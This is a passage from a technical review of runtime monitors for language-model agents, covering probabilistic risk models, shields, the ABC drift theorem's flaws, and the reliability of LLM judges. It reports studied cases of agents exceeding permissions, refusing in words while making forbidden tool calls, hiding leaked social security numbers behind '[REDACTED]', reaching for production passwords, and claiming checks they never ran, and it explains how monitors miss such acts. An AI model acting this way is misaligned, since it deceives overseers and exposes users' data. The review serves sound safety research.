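| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Alert in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

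A monitor that halted tasks at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completed tasks by the same share. ProbGuard does better than this, but only slightly at θ = 0.9. Alerting the agent works better than halting it because the agent can change its plan and continue, although about a third of the unsafe outcomes still occur. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compare ProbGuard with the rule-based AgentSpec on token use, where ProbGuard saved 12%, and on the effort of writing rules, but not on how many violations each prevents.

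### Two histories with the same state

In one session, the refund agent has looked up an order worth 30 euros for a patient customer. In another, it has looked up an order worth 260 euros, staff have refused approval, and the customer has demanded the money five times. The model puts both sessions in the state "order looked up" and gives both a 1% risk of a forbidden refund.

Suppose 90% of sessions in this state are like the easy one, with a risk of 0.1%, and 10% are like the difficult one, with a risk of 9.1%. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, so the learned probability is correct for the state as a whole but far too low for the difficult sessions. The monitor therefore calculates a 99% probability of staying safe for every session in this state. With θ = 0.95, it doesn't intervene in the difficult sessions, although it should, because the agent's probability of staying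 safe in them is only 90.9%.

The shop could add tests for the amount and for a refused approval, but each test can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations per state. At the other extreme, the shop could use the whole conversation as the state. The Markov assumption would then hold automatically, but hardly any state would occur twice, so there would be almost nothing to count. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that tasks in natural language have no ready-made set of states between these extremes, because which details matter depends on the agent's goal.

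Developers can at least test the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks whether a model that also uses the previous state fits the traces better, and whether the transition probabilities change during a session. If the assumption fails either test, its method is to split the traces into more uniform groups before counting transitions.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compares predictions made with and without earlier history on 357 traces of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. It assigns each step one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption that the next level depends only on the current one (p < 0.001). Predictions of the next level were right 75.3% of the time from the current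 level alone, 81.6% with one earlier level, and 83.6% with two. Yet monitors with and without one earlier level both detected 94.7% of violations, with 11.8% false alarms.

The type of task mattered much more than the previous risk level. Starting from "mild" risk, agents writing to clients or colleagues reached a violation within five steps 85% of the time, compared with less than 5% for agents doing system administration and debugging. Pooling all the tasks made "mild" look more dangerous than "critical", with a 46% risk of violation compared with 30%. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain for each of four task types.

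Task type may account for most of the monitor's success. In the full data, all 100 communication traces and 80 of the 100 data-handling traces contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe traces (11.7%). The chain's main advantage over this rule would be its timing, since it warns during the session, on average 3.7 steps before the violation.

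Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, where "violated" is the only state an agent can never leave. The model has no "done" state, although 171 of the recorded sessions ended safely. If the refund agent returned to the start after each properly handled order instead of finishing, its risk of eventually committing a violation would likewise rise from 3.2% to 100%.

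A monitor can also make predictions from the whole session so far. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor to do this and controls false alarms as part of the training. With a small coding agent, the monitor saved 34% of tokens by stopping unpromising runs, at a false-alarm rate of 13.6%.

Such a false-alarm rate is a bigger problem when violations are rare. If a monitor with the detection and false-alarm rates of *SafetyDrift* watched 10,000 sessions of the refund agent, it would catch 298 of 315 breaches and raise about 1,140 false alarms, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

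### Updating the model during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and then leaves it unchanged. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead updates its model after every observed transition and regularly analyses it with the model checker Storm. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a human or trigger an automatic response. Koohestani demonstrates the software on RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent, but doesn't measure whether the alerts prevent failures.

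Updating helps if the agent changes, but old data can keep the estimate from reflecting the change for a long time. Suppose a new language model raises the refund agent's risk of an immediate breach from 2% to 10%. After another 100 visits to the start, the combined count is 30 forbidden refunds in 1,100 visits, so the estimate has risen only to 2.7%. Giving recent sessions more weight would make the estimate respond faster but also make it noisier.

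AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the random result of that action. For example, the refund agent chooses to look up an order, but whether the database responds is random. The model checker can then calculate the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all the ways the agent might choose its actions.

This range is of little use for predicting violations that consist of the agent's own choices. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AgentGuard, suggests a warning when the lowest possible probability of failure exceeds a threshold. For a forbidden refund, that probability is 0 because the agent could always choose to follow the rules, so the warning would never appear, however often the agent broke them. The highest possible probability would be 1, which is no more useful. The approach is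 better suited to failures caused by the environment, such as a program that fails its tests whatever the agent tries.

TriCEGAR replaces AgentGuard's hand-written states with ones learned from traces. It builds a decision tree from the tests that best predict the agent's next tool call. Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented the planned step that refines these states when the model is wrong. TriCEGAR also treats transitions it has never seen as impossible, so it may miss rare violations. *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model propose the states and then learns a Markov chain over them. Either method can still merge the two refund histories if the available tests don't capture what makes one more dangerous.

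### What intervention does to the probabilities

The shop learned its chain from sessions without a monitor. Suppose it sets θ = 0.98. The probability of staying safe is 96.8% under this chain, which is below the threshold, so the monitor reminds the agent at the start of every session to look up the order. The reminder reduces the probability of an immediate breach from 0.02 to 0.002, because the agent looks up the order instead. If the shop re-estimates the chain from these sessions, the probability of staying safe rises to 98.8%. This is above the threshold, so the monitor stops sending the reminder, and the risk returns to 3.2%.

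Halting a session causes a different problem, because nobody finds out how it would have ended. If the shop counts it as safe, it underestimates the risk, and if it counts it as a breach, it treats every false alarm as a correct prediction. The shop could record each intervention as part of the state, so that sessions with and without a reminder have separate probabilities. To do this, it would need more data and would have to run some sessions without the monitor, preferably in a simulation with no real money.

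A fixed model like ProbGuard's avoids this cycle, but its probabilities describe an agent that has never received an alert. After the first alert, the prompt contains text that was not in any training trace. The "probably approximately correct" guarantee also applies only to the agent without intervention, so it does not bound how often the monitored agent breaks a rule.

An accurate prediction does not ensure a good outcome either. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) finds that the outcome of an interruption depends more on how the agent reacts to correction than on how well the monitor predicts failure. Interrupting agents that usually succeeded made them perform worse, sometimes drastically, while agents that often failed improved by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

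The refund agent belongs to the first group. If a reminder in every session prevents 65% of breaches, it prevents about 2 breaches per 100 sessions. If a spoiled session is as bad as a breach, the reminder is worthwhile only when it spoils fewer than about 2 of the 97 sessions that would have gone well. If a breach is ten times as bad as a spoiled session, the limit rises to about 20.

### Shields that need no model of the agent

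*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to enforce a safety rule on agents that learn by trial and error. Before the agent starts, an algorithm computes a "shield" from the rule and a given model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The shield doesn't predict what the agent will do, so the safety guarantee holds whatever the agent tries.

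The algorithm treats safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. An action is safe if, whatever the environment does next, the agent can still avoid every forbidden state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. The shield intervenes only when an action is unsafe.

For the rule against refunds without a lookup, a shield would do the same as a monitor that blocks the call. A shield is more useful when an action that breaks no rule yet could leave the agent unable to prevent a later violation. Suppose the shop requires its agent to keep every promise, and the agent is about to promise a customer 260 euros by this evening, but staff may not approve the payment until tomorrow. A shield would forbid the promise until the approval has arrived, even if staff are nearly always quick. ProbGuard would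 allow the promise if the estimated risk of a violation was low enough.

The model of the environment can be coarse and doesn't need exact probabilities, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to include everything the real environment might do. The shop could probably build such a model for its database and payment service. A model of its customers would have to allow them to write anything or never reply, so a shield could not enforce a rule that requires the customer's cooperation, such as confirming an address before the session ends.

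## Does enforcement keep an agent's drift within bounds?

Drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract. ABC defines a drift score and gives a theorem that, under enforcement, the score fluctuates around a fixed long-run level. The theorem is correct for the equation it assumes, but nobody has shown that agents follow that equation. In the experiment meant to confirm the theorem, drift was still rising when the sessions ended.

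### The drift score

The score at step t combines two parts:

`D(t) = w_c × (share of rules broken at step t) + w_d × JSD(recent actions, reference actions)`

The weights add up to 1. In the sequel to ABC, Bhardwaj and colleagues give defaults of 0.6 for broken rules and 0.4 for the action pattern. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If P gives the share of each type of action in a window of recent steps and Q gives the shares in compliant reference sessions, then:

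`JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2`

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common, so D(t) also lies between 0 and 1.

The refund agent has two hard and four soft rules. Suppose half of its actions in the reference sessions are tool calls and half are replies, but only two of its last eight actions are tool calls. The JSD is then 0.049. If the agent is also breaking one of its six rules, the drift score is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.049, or about 0.12.

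Bhardwaj calls the first part a lagging indicator, because it reacts only after a violation, and the second a leading one, because an agent's pattern of actions may change before it breaks a rule. But the second part is a crude warning. An agent that hasn't changed would make two or fewer tool calls in a window of eight about 14% of the time. The JSD also ignores the order of actions, so an agent that pays before looking up the order has the same action pattern as one that looks it up first. And if more customers dispute their refunds after Christmas, the pattern changes even if the agent does nothing wrong. Bhardwaj acknowledges that an outdated reference can cause false alarms.

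A low drift score can hide a breach, just as a high average hard score can. For example, one payment without a lookup in an otherwise perfect 20-step session gives an average drift of only 0.005.

### From the equation to a long-run level

ABC models drift with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes partly at random:

`dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW`

Here dD is the change in drift during a very short time dt. The term α dt is a constant push away from the contract, which Bhardwaj attributes to effects such as the prompt losing influence as the conversation grows. The term −γD dt pulls drift back towards zero, more strongly when drift is larger. The recovery rate γ is supposed to reflect how often the monitor checks the agent and how forcefully it corrects it. The term σ dW adds random fluctuations, since a language model samples its output. This equation describes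 an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

The long-run mean follows from averaging over many sessions. The random term averages out to zero, so the mean drift m changes at the rate α − γm. It stops changing when γm = α, which gives m = α/γ. From a starting value D₀, the mean approaches this level exponentially:

`m(t) = α/γ + (D₀ − α/γ) · e^(−γt)`

For the variance, let e be the deviation of D from α/γ. During a short time dt, the pull reduces the average of e² by 2γ dt times its current value, and the noise adds σ² dt. The two effects balance when the average of e² equals σ²/(2γ), which is therefore the long-run variance. The long-run distribution is normal, and a standard bound on its upper tail gives:

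`P[ D > α/γ + η ] ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)`

With α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, and time measured in turns, drift has a long-run mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.032. The probability that it exceeds 0.2 at a given moment is at most exp(−5), or 0.7%. Starting from zero, the mean gets halfway to 0.1 in about three and a half turns.

Bhardwaj proves all of these properties for the equation. Applying them to an agent means assuming that its drift follows the equation, with α, γ and σ constant throughout the session and the pull exactly proportional to the current drift. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues write that they carry this part of the theory over without testing it, and none of their experiments in that paper estimates α, γ or σ.

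Bhardwaj defines D in the equation as the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the agent's actions alone, but uses the combined score for D in the experiments.

### Where the equation and the score disagree

According to Bhardwaj, drift stays bounded if γ is greater than α, because α/γ is then below 1. The sequel calls this the design criterion and concludes that it "holds expected drift below 1 indefinitely", but the score can't exceed 1 in any case. An agent with α = 0.09 and γ = 0.1 meets the criterion but has a long-run mean drift of 0.9. With the default weights and six equally weighted rules, it would break at least five of them at an average step. A shop needs a small α/γ, which γ > α doesn't guarantee.

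The equation also allows negative drift, although the drift score can't be negative. Bhardwaj considers this harmless as long as the standard deviation is small compared with the mean. But stronger enforcement makes the problem worse, because the mean falls in proportion to 1/γ and the standard deviation only to 1/√γ. If γ rises from 0.2 to 2 in the earlier example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.01, and the model predicts negative drift 16% of the time. The approximation is therefore worst for the well-controlled agents that a company would want to certify.

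A good agent's score doesn't look like a normal distribution. With six rules, the share of broken rules is 0 at most steps and occasionally jumps to 1/6 or 2/6, so a bell curve around 0.01 describes it poorly.

At the other extreme, an agent without a contract has γ = 0, so its mean drift grows by α every turn. With α = 0.02, mean drift would pass 1 after 50 turns, even though drift cannot exceed 1. Enforcement is the only restoring force in the model, so the model is built on the assumption that agents without a contract keep drifting further.

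### Checking the design rule

A developer might want to know how large γ must be for drift to stay below a limit Dmax with probability at least 1 − ε. Setting η = Dmax − α/γ in the tail bound and rearranging gives:

`(γDmax − α)² ≥ γσ² · ln(1/ε)`

This is a quadratic inequality in γ, and the smallest suitable γ is the larger of its two roots. Bhardwaj also offers a simplified version for cases where the noise is small:

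`γ ≥ α/Dmax + σ√(2 ln(1/ε)) / (2Dmax)`

The second term has the wrong units. If time is measured in turns, γ and α/Dmax are rates per turn, but σ is a rate per square root of a turn. The two terms therefore can't be added, and the answer depends on the unit of time. With α = 0.5, Dmax = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the simplified rule gives γ = 2.88 per turn. If the developer measures time in blocks of ten turns and converts the answer back, the rule gives 2.62 per turn.

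A correct approximation comes from writing γ = α/Dmax + x in the inequality, with x small. The left side becomes x²Dmax², and the right side is roughly (α/Dmax)σ² ln(1/ε), so:

`γ ≈ α/Dmax + σ√(α · ln(1/ε) / Dmax³)`

The table compares the three versions using the same numbers. The last column gives the long-run probability, under the model, that drift exceeds 0.2 at a given moment. The developer asked for this probability to be at most 1%.

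| Rule | Required γ | Probability that drift exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified rule as published | 2.88 | 10% |
| Corrected approximation | 3.35 | 0.4% |
| Exact rule | 3.50 | 0.1% |

The simplified rule misses its target by a factor of ten, even though the noise in this example meets Bhardwaj's condition for being small. The exact rule is safe but somewhat stricter than necessary, because the tail bound is loose. The sequel omits the rule when it restates the theorem.

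Even the exact rule covers only one moment at a time. Small risks add up over a session, as they do with single-step compliance, so a contract about whole sessions needs a stricter ε.

A larger difficulty is that developers cannot set γ directly. They can make the monitor check more often or send sterner prompts, but they have to measure how much either change affects γ.

### The 12-turn experiment

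Bhardwaj tested the theorem's predictions on four language models acting as financial advisers. Each model completed 30 sessions under a 12-rule contract and 30 without it, for a total of 240 sessions. Each session lasted 12 turns, compared with six in ABC's main experiment, which used the same tasks and contract.

| Model under contract | Mean drift, 6 turns | Mean drift, 12 turns | Highest drift, 12 turns |
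|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.264 |

Bhardwaj interprets the results as confirmation that drift levels off, and reports a bound of D* < 0.27. But D* denotes the long-run mean, α/γ, and the bound is based on 0.264, the highest drift observed. A 12-turn experiment has a highest value even if drift would have kept rising, so this maximum doesn't show that drift levels off.

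The shape of the curves is evidence against drift settling. If drift starts below its long-run level, the equation predicts a quick rise that flattens out. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12. According to Bhardwaj, the other models also began with a stable phase and drifted more in the second half. The experiment ended too early to show whether drift would level off at a higher value.

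The equation fits the data with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) between 0.49 and 0.75. This doesn't settle whether drift stays within bounds, because a fit this good is possible with no restoring force. Suppose a score stays at one level for eight turns and at a higher level for the last four. A straight line that rises without limit fits those scores with an R² of 0.67, and the equation's mean curve becomes a straight line as γ approaches zero.

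If the drift score were just the share of broken rules, then with 12 rules a drift of 0.083 would mean one broken rule per turn, and 0.169 would mean about two. The six-turn experiment supports this reading, since mean drift equals the share of broken rules for each of the seven models that Bhardwaj tested in it, up to rounding. GPT-5.2, for example, broke no hard rules and 6.07 soft ones per session, out of 6 × 12 = 72 checks, and 6.07/72 is 0.084. The action pattern, which was supposed to give early warning, has no visible effect on the published figures.

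So GPT-5.2's drift seems to have risen because the model began to break one more rule around turn 9. The session mean of 0.109 implies that drift averaged about 0.16 over the last four turns, so most of the increase must have come quickly. A rule about a running total could cause such a jump, and the contract includes an advisory limit on cost, but the published figures don't show which rule it was.

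Bhardwaj also ran 600 six-turn sessions with different parts of the contract removed, which should have shown directly whether recovery reduces drift. Without recovery, γ should fall and drift should rise. Yet each of the four models had the same mean drift to three decimal places with and without recovery, for instance 0.153 for Mistral Large 3. Drift was also unchanged when the contract contained no rules.

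Bhardwaj takes this to mean that the drift score depends on the agent's actions and not on the rules. That doesn't explain why the score equals the share of rules broken under the full contract. Separate sessions would also rarely agree so exactly, so the figures probably come from the same underlying data. If so, the comparison can't be used to measure the effect of recovery. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues report fixing an incorrect divergence term in a drift computation, but they don't say which earlier results it affected.

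The experiment also has no comparison group for drift. Bhardwaj predicted that drift would grow without a contract and that the gap between sessions with and without one would widen. Neither prediction was tested, because the software recorded no drift score for the sessions without a contract, on the grounds that there was nothing to measure them against. The monitor could have scored drift in those sessions afterwards against the same 12 rules, as it did to count soft violations. It found at most 0.67 soft violations per session without a contract, compared with 9.8 to 19.3 with one. This difference doesn't show that contracts increase drift. Bhardwaj and colleagues write in the sequel that the count without a contract is close to zero by construction, so it can't serve as a baseline either.

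### Drift in other studies

Bhardwaj cites Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) as evidence that agents drift in practice. The paper defines an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, such as how consistently agents choose tools and how often humans have to intervene. In 847 simulated workflows, which involved no real agents, the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. This acceleration is the opposite of what ABC's equation predicts, but it shows only what Rath's model of agents implies, so it neither confirms nor refutes ABC.

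Experiments with real models have had mixed results. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as a conversation went on. One of them, by Li, Liu and others (2024), found significant drift within eight rounds. A proposed explanation is that the original instruction has less influence as more text accumulates after it, which resembles ABC's constant push α.

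Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no such growth over eight to ten turns. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. This measure has no upper limit, so it could in principle have kept growing. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed constraints on format, tone and length while the user made increasingly contradictory requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated within a band, even when nobody intervened.

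This is evidence against the idea that drift grows without limit unless a contract constrains it. Reminders also seem to help somewhat. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and a language model acting as judge rated the replies 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale.

Dongre and colleagues go further and argue that a restoring force keeps the divergence near an equilibrium. Their evidence is a regression of each change in divergence on its current value:

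`D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)`

The regression can't distinguish a restoring force from independent noise. All the fitted slopes b are negative, which means that high values tend to be followed by a fall. Dice rolls have the same property, since the roll after a six is usually lower. If each value is an independent draw around a fixed average, b is exactly −1, and four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25.

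The other two slopes are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose slope with reminders was −2.44. Under the fitted equation, each deviation from equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would grow. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The finding that divergence stayed roughly level doesn't depend on this analysis, but it covers only short conversations, and divergence measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, not whether it breaks rules.

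Real work sessions can last much longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and tests 23 models on one of those sessions. After a long session, even leading models could depart from their usual style of addressing users. A single corrective prompt restored that style in nearly all cases, and the effect didn't noticeably wear off during the test. This supports the idea behind recovery, at least for soft rules about tone. But the lasting effect of one prompt differs from ABC's continuous pull, which has to keep working against a constant push.

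Reminding a model of a rule may not help if the model can still state it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested seven models on 38 research briefs with hard constraints while a user pressed for changes over several turns. Some models broke constraints that they could still restate correctly. The measured rate of these violations depended on which language model judged the answers, but the overall effect of pressure on compliance did not. A customer who keeps insisting may therefore be a bigger problem for the refund agent than a long conversation.

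Violations also depend strongly on the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that exceed their permissions, for example by using data or tools outside their assignment. The researchers ran every task four times. If an agent overstepped at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of that task's runs on average. ABC's equation treats differences between sessions as random fluctuations around one level, but these differences are mostly stable features of the tasks.

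A single long-run level can then hide a type of request that the agent handles badly, just as an overall p can hide how it behaves with customers who pressure it. To find out whether enforcement reduces drift, the shop would have to measure drift separately for each type of request, in sessions as long as its real ones, and compare sessions with and without recovery.

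## Does the monitor see what the agent really does?

A monitor checks a contract against data fields that other software fills in. If a field is wrong, the verdict is wrong, and so is any certificate that counts that verdict. Software can read exact facts, such as the amount of a refund, almost without error, but it is much less reliable at judging meaning, such as whether a reply misleads the customer. The monitor may miss some kinds of violation altogether.

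### Where the fields come from

Suppose the shop adds a hard rule that no reply may contain another customer's personal data. In ABC, the test could be `output.pii_detected == false`, where PII stands for personally identifiable information. The evaluator only compares the field with `false`. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, a separate program, such as a scanner for personal data or a classifier for tone, has to supply such values.

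ABC's benchmark consists of 200 synthetic traces whose fields already have values, so it doesn't test the programs that set those values. The evaluator found every violation in the traces, but it would have done so even if a scanner used to set those values missed every home address.

The connection between scanner and evaluator can also fail. In an early version of AgentAssert, one adapter nested the fields and another used flat names. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that a rule about `output.pii_detected` worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false during measurement, so the same contract had two compliance rates. All adapters now use flat names.

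How far the shop can trust a field depends on what the rule needs to know.

| What the rule needs | Example | Source of the value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the tool call | The refund is at most 200 euros | The call's arguments | Wrong field name or currency |
| A fact from outside the conversation | A member of staff approved the refund | The shop's approval system | A false or outdated record |
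| A judgement of meaning | The reply doesn't mislead the customer about their rights | A classifier or language model | Missed violations and false alarms |

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) splits its safety checks similarly. Code checks tool arguments, results and changes to the environment, and a language model judges violations that depend on what a request or action means.

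The approval rule shows why outside evidence matters. If the agent can add an entry to `approved` because a customer writes "your colleague already agreed", the rule passes on false data. *HASTE* (2026), which generates protective software for agents, describes a safer pattern in which the agent may take a sensitive action only if system records, not just the user's claims, support its key details. The shop's monitor would therefore read approvals directly from the staff system. It still couldn't detect whether a member of staff had clicked on the wrong order.

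### What a clean record proves

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 sessions and flags none. If it never misses a violation, the 95% upper bound on the share of violating sessions is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.30%. If it catches each violating session with probability 0.8, the 0.30% is a bound on the violations it would catch, and the bound on all violations is higher:

`0.30% / 0.8 ≈ 0.37%`

The 0.8 is itself an estimate. If the shop tested the detector on 50 sessions with known violations and it caught 40, the exact 95% interval for its catch rate starts at 66%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the shop can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the catch rate and 2.5% for the clean record. The bound on violations then rises to about 0.56%.

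*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that include both sources of uncertainty, based on a sample labelled by both humans and the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit.

These corrections assume that new violations are as easy to catch as the ones in the sample. Suppose the detector catches every leaked address except those in Polish, which made up a fifth of the sample. Its catch rate on the sample is 80%, but if all 1,000 sessions contained a Polish address, it would flag none of them. If the detector always misses a kind of violation, unflagged sessions can't put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs, however many there are.

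*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method for judges whose error rates differ between subgroups. This helps if the shop already knows to treat Polish separately. To find blind spots it doesn't know about, the shop needs people to read a random sample of the sessions that the detector passed. If they read 299 and find no violations, the shop can be 95% confident that at most 1% of passed sessions contain one. They would have to read just as many without a detector, so a detector with unknown blind spots can find violations but saves little of the work needed for a certificate.

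A catch rate measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates depend on the traces it reads, and recommends random audits with known sampling probabilities. The shop should measure its detector's catch rate again after switching to a new model.

### What false alarms do to the numbers

Suppose 1% of sessions contain a violation, and the detector catches 80% of those but also flags 6% of compliant sessions. It flags 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.06 = 6.7% of all sessions. If the shop counts every flag as a violation, even an agent that never breaks the contract can't score much above 94% compliance.

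The usual correction subtracts the expected false alarms:

`violation rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)`

With the correct numbers, this gives back 1%. If the shop believes the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 6%, the result is 2.3%, and if it believes the rate is 7%, the result is negative. For rare violations, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can affect the result more than the agent's behaviour does. Having people check the flagged sessions is more reliable. Out of 1,000 sessions, they would read about 67 and find about 8 violations.

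False alarms are especially disruptive when a detector can block actions. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each compliant step, independently of the others, it interrupts 18% of compliant 20-step sessions.

### How well language models judge agents

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this by putting known errors into correct traces. The agents worked with the anonymised records of 100 patients. Each of the 416 faulty traces contained one error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight language models judged the faulty and correct versions separately.

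The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often the judges flagged the faulty version than the correct one. In all four rows, the judges had the same instruction, to look for errors step by step.

| What the judge received | Correct traces flagged | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
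| Also the tool calls | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| Also the replies from the patient record | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

An agent that skips a laboratory test can still give the same final answer as one that runs it. When that happens, even a better judge could not tell the two apart from the answer alone. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 traces with a skipped test. Giving judges the agent's reasoning as well made them worse at detecting that the agent had misreported a clinical value, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value look plausible.

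MedGemma, which is trained on medical data, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining language-model judges with a rule-based checker caught 97% of the errors. But these errors involved the kind of details that rule-based checkers look for, such as the patient's identity and the dose, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of unplanned errors.

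Results from real use can be much worse. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the automatic quality gate of a food-ordering agent with a thorough human review. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another.

The judge was only partly responsible for the missed defects. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes affected its result. The figures don't show how many notes were correct, but better software around the same judge would probably have caught more defects.

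Zhang and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover the true defect rate when a gate flags nothing. That is true of this gate, which had shown no ability to catch such defects. But if a gate is known to catch 80% of them, a clean record still gives an upper bound on the defect rate, as in the example above.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that language-model judges misclassified 9% to 24% of traces from agents that operate mobile phones. A 9% error rate may be acceptable for comparing two agents, but it is far too high to certify 99% compliance without correction.

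### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two judges that each miss 20% of violations will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the second judge adds nothing if it misses the same violations as the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The task was to classify short texts, so the numbers may differ for agent traces. Adding a different type of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models repeated many of the language models' errors.

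A judge can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread the shop's refund policy in the same way, the judge approves the wrong refund. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. Such errors make the agent look better than it is, so a certificate based on the judge's verdicts can overstate the agent's compliance.

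In the sequel to ABC, Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every task with code that checked things like refund arithmetic and whether a mandatory disclaimer was present. Code can't detect whether the rest of the message contradicts the disclaimer.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A monitor that reads only replies can miss what the agent does with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with manipulative requests in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. It used code to check the tool calls and a text search to look for a refusal in the final message.

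The models refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs, even when the prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The refusal came after the last tool call, so a model may have retrieved the data, recognised the problem and withheld the data from the user. It would still have broken any rule against retrieving the data. The definition of a forbidden call was also strict, and in four of the six fields it included any call to a data tool. The same tests flagged 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests. At least one of those was a real overreach, in which a model asked to check one setting retrieved the whole configuration.

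GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing the real social security numbers to a tool, so a scanner that reads only replies would detect no personal data. In another run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls.

Blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from tool results reduced leaks in the replies by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. These measures had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points.

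The opposite mismatch also occurs. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that compares an agent's replies with its tool calls. In one example, a weather agent answers a question about Tokyo from memory instead of calling its weather service. The refund agent could also write "I've checked your order" without a lookup. AgentTrust reduces the score for such a reply to zero, however good the text is.

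### Asking the agent for evidence

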